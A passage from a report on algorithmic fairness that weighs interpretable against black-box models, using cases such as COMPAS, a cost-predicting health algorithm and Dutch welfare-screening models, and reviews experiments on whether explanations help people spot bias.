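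*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence by comparing a foundation model trained to treat groups more equally with three ordinary models on 12 tasks. One version reduced the gap in selection rates by 49.5% relative to the foundation model TabPFN, 51.0% relative to XGBoost and 50.5% relative to logistic regression. Since these reductions were almost the same, the three ordinary models must have had similar gaps on average, despite their very different complexity. For gaps in error rates, the reduction was largest against logistic regression (51.3%) and smallest against XGBoost (43.4%), which suggests that the simplest of the three treated groups slightly less equally than the others. Training for fairness affected the gaps much more than the choice among the three ordinary models did, but it lowered accuracy by about 4% to 5%.

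Groups can also differ in how much their members would have to change to get a better decision. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compared logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on five datasets and found that this gap between groups did not differ substantially between models. On Taiwanese credit data, the gap in the number of inputs people had to change was largest for logistic regression, at 0.78, compared with 0.15 for boosted trees. The paper attributes this to particular features of that dataset. Five datasets are too few to rule out a link between model complexity and the size of the gap, but there was no sign of a strong one.

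One experiment did find that simpler models treated groups more equally. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used income data from a district in California and trained a second model, called an inspector, to detect unequal treatment from the SHAP values of the first. Decision trees with one or two levels treated groups less unequally than more complex models. Inequality grew with complexity, then levelled off once models were moderately complex. The method may partly explain this, since a tree with a single test uses only one input and gives the inspector little information. Few organisations would use a tree that small.

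### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Within a single type of model, there may be many versions that predict equally well but treat groups differently. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, 70 of whom would repay:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 65 who repay, 15 who default | 50 who repay, 0 who default | 40 |
| Model 2 | 60 who repay, 10 who default | 60 who repay, 10 who default | 40 |

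Both models are right about 160 of the 200 people, with 80% accuracy in each group. But Model 1 approves 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, while Model 2 approves 70 in each. A bank that compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model 2, and might never find out that it existed. This is one consequence of a large Rashomon set (many models with nearly the lowest error). Rudin uses large Rashomon sets as an argument for simple models.

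US discrimination law gives such alternatives a formal role. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a disparate-impact case works. A rejected applicant first shows that the lender's process has an unequal effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it. The lender can reply that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need, as Model 2 would in a case about Model 1.

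Black, Koepke and Kim argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. They think companies should therefore have to look for one before they use a model, because a company can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found a fairer one. Applicants are in a much worse position to search because they lack the training data and the staff.

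Laufer and colleagues agree that such models usually exist, but show that a good score on past data cannot prove that a model is a real alternative. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old records and also approve every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants, but no bank could use it. More realistic models can have the same fault, because a flexible enough model can fit whatever data the parties use to judge it. A court has no fresh data to test the proposed model on, so Laufer and colleagues think the court must also consider whether the model would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. Simpler alternatives have an advantage because they are less likely to have merely fitted past cases.

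Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a fairer model with the same performance is, in general, a problem with no known efficient solution. They don't think this excuses companies from trying. When they randomly generated many alternative models on real datasets, some had smaller gaps between groups on unseen cases, sometimes with no loss of performance. Companies can therefore often improve on their model without finding the best one.

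Whether an interpretable model counts as "equally accurate" can depend on how much extra error is allowed. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) looked for linear models with close to the lowest possible error on a set of income data. Some qualified at a margin of 0.001 when logistic regression was used to estimate the lowest possible error, but none qualified below 0.008 when XGBoost was used. A company that uses its best black-box model as the standard may therefore exclude simpler and fairer models that would make less than one extra error per 100 decisions.

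US federal regulators have recently retreated from this area of law. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over those changes on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the changes survive, lenders will have less legal reason to look for a model like Model 2, even if one is easy to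 find.

### When complexity creates bias and when it hides it

Complexity is most likely to create bias when a cue works for most people but fails for a small group, and the model has enough capacity to memorise the exceptions. Choosing models by average accuracy makes this worse. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the models it studies, relying on a spurious cue can improve predictions for cases that resemble the training data. A developer who removes the cue may therefore see the test score fall. Balancing the training data or testing each group separately reduces the danger, and developers can do both with a black-box model.

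A simple model is riskier than a complex one when it leaves out facts that would distinguish strong applicants in a disadvantaged group, or when a small group needs a rule of its own. More complexity helps only if the organisation has collected those facts and has enough records from the group to learn from. If it has neither, a flexible model's predictions will be guesses, possibly based on proxies. When the data has a few meaningful columns and a lot of noise, as the FICO data does, there is less reason to expect either kind of model to treat groups more equally. A developer can then look among the models that predict equally well for one with a smaller gap between groups.

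The claim that complexity hides bias holds more widely, but it applies mainly to the causes of gaps between groups, less to the gaps themselves. An audit can find a gap in any model's outputs, but finding the cause is much harder with a black box. Fuster and colleagues had to train additional models with data on race to estimate how much of the random forest's advantage came from reconstructing race. By contrast, anyone who reads the CORELS rule list can see that it uses sex.

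However, reading a simple model does not reveal everything. If the bank in the lending example published the rule that omits the work record, a reader would see nothing objectionable in it and no sign that 20 people in group B were better risks than their scores implied. Someone would have to compare the rule with a model that used more of the data to discover that.

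## Where bias was hidden in systems used on people

In the best-documented cases of biased models, the model's complexity was seldom the main reason the bias was hard to find. One company kept secret how it calculated a score that US courts use, and hospitals overlooked the bias in another score because it accurately predicted the wrong thing. An interpretable model would have made some of these faults easier to trace, but interpretable models can also be biased, as was the one the city of Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

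### COMPAS

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of rearrest from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with defendants' later arrests. They used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists kept the people assessed before trial, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest.

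| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored below 5, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have had a medium or high score. To find this, the journalists needed the scores, the arrest records and each defendant's race, but not the formula that produced the scores.

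Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. It could defend the score with the last row of the table, because a score of 5 or more meant roughly the same thing for both groups. This is the conflict between fairness measures that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved, and it arises here because the groups had different rearrest rates. Publishing the formula would not have settled which measure should count. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which uses the same Florida data, argues that even a score with no predictive bias can harm one group disproportionately, depending on how and where officials use it.

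According to ProPublica, Northpointe revealed that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Those calculations would have helped to explain the gap between Black and White defendants. Without them, the journalists had to estimate the effect of race. They calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal histories and later arrests.

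That estimate sorted defendants into only three age bands. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the formula from public data. The score seemed to depend on age in a curve rather than a straight line, contrary to the company's description. After the researchers subtracted that curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. Anyone with the formula could have checked this directly. The exact percentages are also open to question, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports a problem in how ProPublica built its two-year data sets.

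Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. *The Age of Secrecy* suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and a defendant who can't see the calculation can't check it. Judges may also not know what a score means for a particular defendant. Of the women COMPAS rated as high risk, 47.5% were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

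A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis challenged the use of a formula he could not examine, and lost. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that the state's Supreme Court thought his sentence would have been the same without the score, but urged courts to be cautious and sceptical about using COMPAS.

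COMPAS's secret formula may have added very little. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. A linear model using only age and number of previous convictions nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that the two models were almost identical in accuracy and bias.

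A court could therefore have replaced COMPAS with a formula that fits on a card and lost almost no accuracy, but the gap in errors would have remained. Loomis would have been able to check his age and convictions, work out the score himself, and argue about how much each factor should count.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 compared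 with 3.8.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to care for poor patients, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

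Obermeyer and colleagues found this gap without looking inside the model, by linking its scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. They could trace the gap to its cause because they also had the algorithm's inputs and knew its target. The target was already known in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had assessed ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

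One of the study's two estimates of how many more Black patients a better score would select comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used information about how ill patients turned out to be, which a real model can only predict.

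In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at predicting cost than the total-cost model. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the total-cost model selected.

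Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

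An interpretable model trained to predict cost would have had the same fault. Its curves would probably have looked sensible, with more diagnoses leading to higher scores, and race would not have appeared among the inputs. A reader might have wondered why past spending had so much weight. But asking what the score predicted would have been a quicker way to find the fault, and people can ask that about a black box just as easily.

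### When leaving out inputs helps

A careful choice of inputs might have reduced the harm, though a simpler model would not have corrected the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models to predict cost. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts. The smaller model selected more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

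Arrests illustrate their explanation. Suppose two people have each been arrested three times, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. She has probably committed fewer crimes than the other person, so if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, she is less likely to commit another. But police are more likely to arrest her again. A model that predicts arrests will give her a higher score because of where she lives, even though her risk of offending is lower.

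Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the proxy that the model predicts, X the inputs it keeps, and Z an input it might drop. If the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, dropping Z improves predictions of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z tends to rise as the proxy rises and fall as the true outcome rises, or the reverse. Dropping Z makes the model worse at predicting the proxy, so a developer who relies on an ordinary test score would have reason to keep it.

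This complicates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's argument that leaving out inputs harms disadvantaged groups, because their proof assumes a sound target. When the target is faulty, an extra input can help the model reproduce the fault. Developers usually can't measure the true outcome, so they need to know something about how the records arose to decide which inputs to drop. The smaller health model was still not simple, because it had 128 inputs, which most people could not take in at once.

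When the data include several possible targets, developers can compare them before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity. Its developers report that, using records from only 1,024 patients, it could identify the fairest target among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. It would be less useful to an organisation that had recorded only costs.

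### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of having broken the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Investigators could visit people's homes, and even a small paperwork mistake could lead to a cut in benefits. The model was a boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

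Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the material it needed to test the model. The city handed over the code and the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but accidentally included them in the code behind a page of charts.

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a woman and one with everyone listed as a man, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the group the model would flag. In the same test for language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one with the opposite traits.

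These results show that the model treated people differently because of their gender and language. The journalists could not tell whether it made more mistakes about some groups, because they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules. Some of their invented profiles may also have combined traits that rarely occur together.

The model's 500 trees made it hard to follow, but much of the problem was visible in its list of inputs, which included gender. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but officials confirmed they had not used it. The city suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists published their findings, and said that its own assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. It later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

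An interpretable model would have shown how much each input counted. For gender, a simple sum might have described the model quite well, since being a woman raised the average score by similar amounts for people with children (0.018) and without (0.022). Readable curves could also have drawn attention to age, the most important input. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, although that age group made up about 7% of recipients. An EBM's age curves, fitted to different resamples of the data, would probably have differed from one another for people under 27.

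The city also gained little from its complicated model. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would take over from caseworkers in selecting which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports confirm that it was an EBM with 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted outside experts and a council that represented welfare recipients, whose objections led it to use fewer inputs. The council still wanted the city to abandon the project.

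The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. An EBM can learn a caseworker's prejudice from such labels as easily as any other model can.

The city tested the first version on real applications before letting it affect anyone. Investigators checked the cases it flagged, and the city compared the results for different groups:

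| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to equalise the second row, so that each group had a similar burden of needless investigations. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. On the last measure, however, the model was wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch applicant.

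Developers then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link between nationality and the "deserved investigation" label, and in new tests the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared.

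In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check also led to more investigations than before, but it was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed them. The city ended the pilot that November.

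The reasons for the reversal are unclear. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. The pilot was small, so chance may have played a part. Even a reader who understood all 15 curves could not have learned from them who would apply that summer, or which applicants investigators would find had made mistakes.

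The city's audit also missed a disparity affecting full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports found that they were more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting had increased this gap. Amsterdam said it had not examined whether applicants had children. The interpretable model made it easier to see how each application got its score, but someone still had to think of checking whether parents were wrongly flagged more often.

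When the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It returned to that process after the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, caseworkers reviewed the same applications as Smart Check during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, so there would be no direct comparison for those months.

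### The lawsuit against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026)). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026)).

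In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the California-law claims against Workday because the company's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The case is a proposed class action, in which Mobley wants to sue on behalf of other applicants as well.

The ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that Workday's software was biased, because at that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. As of July 2026, the discrimination claims remained allegations.

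Mobley's rejections alone cannot prove the claim. If employers interviewed 2% of applicants for each job and their decisions were independent, a typical person who applied for 100 jobs would still have a 13% chance of getting no interviews. To show an unequal effect, his lawyers would need data on how often the software screened out applicants from different groups. Rejected applicants don't have those data, since each sees only their own results. No one can judge whether an interpretable model would have helped until the parties establish what the software did and whether it discriminated.

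### Which systems get investigated

Reports of biased systems cannot show how common bias is, because journalists and researchers do not study a random sample. A welfare model that works well is unlikely to make the news. Access also determines which failures people hear about, and the worst systems may belong to organisations that refuse every request. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam gave it fuller access than any of the dozens of other cities. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because of Florida's open-records laws, and Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's cooperation.

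Counting scandals can also make one kind of model look more dangerous than it is because it is used more often. Suppose public bodies use 900 black boxes and 100 interpretable models, and 10% of each kind are biased. If journalists exposed every biased system, they would report on 90 black boxes and 10 interpretable models.

None of these organisations ran two models on the same people that differed only in whether staff could understand them. Dressel and Farid came closest, but their two-input model differed from COMPAS in its inputs as well as its form. Amsterdam and Rotterdam differed in much more than their choice of model. Rotterdam ranked people who already received welfare, while Amsterdam screened new applicants, and only Amsterdam's data allowed a comparison of wrongful flags between groups. Smart Check's record therefore shows that an interpretable model can be biased, but not whether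 a boosted ensemble would have done better or worse.

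## Whether explanations help people notice bias

Experiments give little support to the idea that explanations of a model help people notice its bias. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles connecting explainability with fairness and found that their claims were often vague about who would benefit and how. Whether an explanation helps depends on who is using it. A developer can run a model thousands of times and compare the results, while a doctor has a few minutes with one patient and a refused applicant sees only her own decision. The evidence of benefit is strongest for developers, although it comes mostly from individual cases rather than experiments.

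### Seeing the weights of a simple model

In the largest set of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 laypeople online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model with either two inputs or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same price, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw.

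The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input version with its weights hidden. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by always copying the model's price.

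The researchers then tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

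Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and seeing the weights made no significant difference among those who were warned.

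The participants were laypeople doing short tasks, and overpricing an apartment is different from making a biased decision about a person. But a loan officer could also focus on a formula and miss something unusual in an applicant's file. The researchers benefited more from seeing the weights than the participants did. They designed the trick apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, and they noted that this would have been harder with a black box.

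### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might do better because they know the subject. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The study was designed to show each clinician three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's output.

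One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that figure, in percentage points.

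| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps seemed to recover 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful effect is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

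A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what information the model took from them. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to realise that the model may be measuring bone density, and that bone density is a proxy for age. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. This evidence suggests that such review is a weak safeguard, at least when the explanation is a heatmap.

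Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians and other users, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

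Other studies have found that explanations make people more accurate, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that people may simply have trusted the model more. Suppose a doctor is right about 70 patients in 100 and a model is right about 90. If a meaningless chart led her to copy the model every time, her accuracy would rise to 90%. She would also accept all ten of its mistakes, and if most of them concerned older patients, her higher overall accuracy would hide the bias. Researchers call this over-reliance, and to detect it they have to count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

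### Why professionals may still prefer explainable models

Some professionals would give up accuracy for a model they can understand. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied experts who estimate the production costs of new products at a German car manufacturer. The experts could choose a boosted ensemble, a linear regression, or a method that estimates from similar past products. The ensemble was the most accurate, but they preferred it in only a few situations.

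Explainability mattered more to the experts when a project was unpredictable or at an early stage, when the estimate covered a complete product, and when there was a large gap between the estimated cost and the target. Experts then have more reason to question an estimate and combine it with knowledge that isn't in the model. They also have to defend their figures to engineers and managers. The strength of the preference is uncertain, because Hammann and Wouters got different results from direct and indirect measures.

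The experts' preference for the simpler model doesn't show that they would make better estimates or notice more mistakes with it. Bell and colleagues cite research in which employees preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with no explanations. The carmaker's experts can eventually find out whether the simpler model helped them, because the company will learn what each product costs, but a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

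### Developers looking for an unknown fault

An engineer might inherit a neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays partly by recognising a hospital's printed tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help her discover this if she did not already suspect the tag. They trained networks on images in which a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background was a cue to one of the answers. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the one associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

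On images without the cue, the explanations of faulty and sound networks did not differ enough to reveal the fault reliably, so an engineer who checked only untagged X-rays might see nothing wrong. If she knew about the cue and checked images containing it, methods that highlight important parts of an image could reveal a tag or stripes, but they were worse at revealing blur. They also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use, so she might spend time fixing a fault that didn't exist.

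Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend using the classifier. Some had been warned that it might rely on misleading cues. None of the explanations effectively revealed this fault to participants who had not been warned.

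Only one method helped people who had received the warning, and only when the cues were visible. This method measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so developers can't use it to test for a concept they haven't thought of. Amsterdam's auditors had the same problem when they didn't compare parents with other applicants.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc methods may reveal unknown cues. Its tests measured whether the explanations contained the necessary information, not whether people would notice it. Someone looking at a few dozen images may not see a faint difference that a statistical test can detect.

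Developers can probably notice bias more easily in tabular data, because every column has a name. A chart showing that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of death is much easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Researchers had similar success with text when they used LIME to discover that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes another success, in which researchers used LIME on models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. They found that the models relied largely on static facts, which a young person cannot change, and they could then try to reduce the bias.

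These cases show that explanations can help developers, but not how often they do. Researchers are more likely to publish an example in which LIME found a fault than one in which it missed a fault that nobody knew about. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* calls the explanations essential to finding the bias in the reoffending models, but counting the models' errors for each group might also have revealed it.

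### When an explanation mentions sex

Even when people suspect bias, an explanation may not show them which decisions to change. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) asked 600 laypeople to judge from 14 short online biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters may need software for similar tasks when they search for candidates online. Participants saw a model's recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

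The model was right about eight people and made six mistakes that followed stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group of participants saw no explanations. A second saw LIME highlight words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw it highlight words that predict a person's sex, including "husband" and "wife" as well as less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The two sets of highlights came from different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups saw the same recommendations.

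Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time with no explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. People who saw gendered words rejected the model's advice 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words (Gallaga, *When Should Humans Override AI?*). But they rejected good advice as well as bad, and were no better at telling the two apart.

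The gendered words did change who was mislabelled. With no explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. That gap of about 19 points fell to 9.7 points among participants who saw gendered words, partly because they mislabelled more men. The gap grew among those who saw job-related words. Participants who saw gendered words had shifted errors between women and men without getting better at finding them, though someone who wants only to equalise error rates could still call the smaller gap an improvement.

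On a five-point scale of fairness, people rated the model that used job-related words 3.53 on average and the one that used gendered words 2.54, although the two models' recommendations were equally biased. People seem to have judged fairness by whether the model used words connected with sex. Assuming that a lender can prevent discrimination by deleting the column for race is the same mistake. People who thought the model least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest rejected 31%. A company could therefore make staff more likely to follow a biased model by showing them only respectable-looking reasons.

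An inaccurate explanation was probably not the cause, because Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regressions so that LIME could describe them faithfully. Participants saw which words mattered, but they did not see error rates for men and women, from which they could have learned more about the bias.

### Irrelevant details and direct warnings

More information can even make people less likely to notice crude discrimination. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) invented a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was 93.7% accurate on past candidates because so few of them failed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

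The researchers showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. Some people saw only these and a few facts about where the model came from. Others also saw statistics about its accuracy. The rest saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and descriptions of similar past candidates. The additional information was true but did not show how the model worked. For example, the descriptions of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

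People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than the people who saw the least. The group that saw the least was the most likely to report a problem involving race or sex (12 of 28 people did), but nobody in any group fully worked out the rule.

The study was small, and only one of its four fairness questions, the one about race, produced a significant difference between groups. Correll and colleagues designed the displays to distract people, so the results do not show that an honest SHAP chart would have the same effect. Such a chart might have revealed that the model used only race and sex. But a company could fill a screen with the same sort of accurate detail without intending to mislead anyone.

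Another approach is to tell people directly that a model may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 laypeople who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The researchers adapted profiles from the Florida COMPAS data so that Black and White men and women had matching criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a model's recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias.

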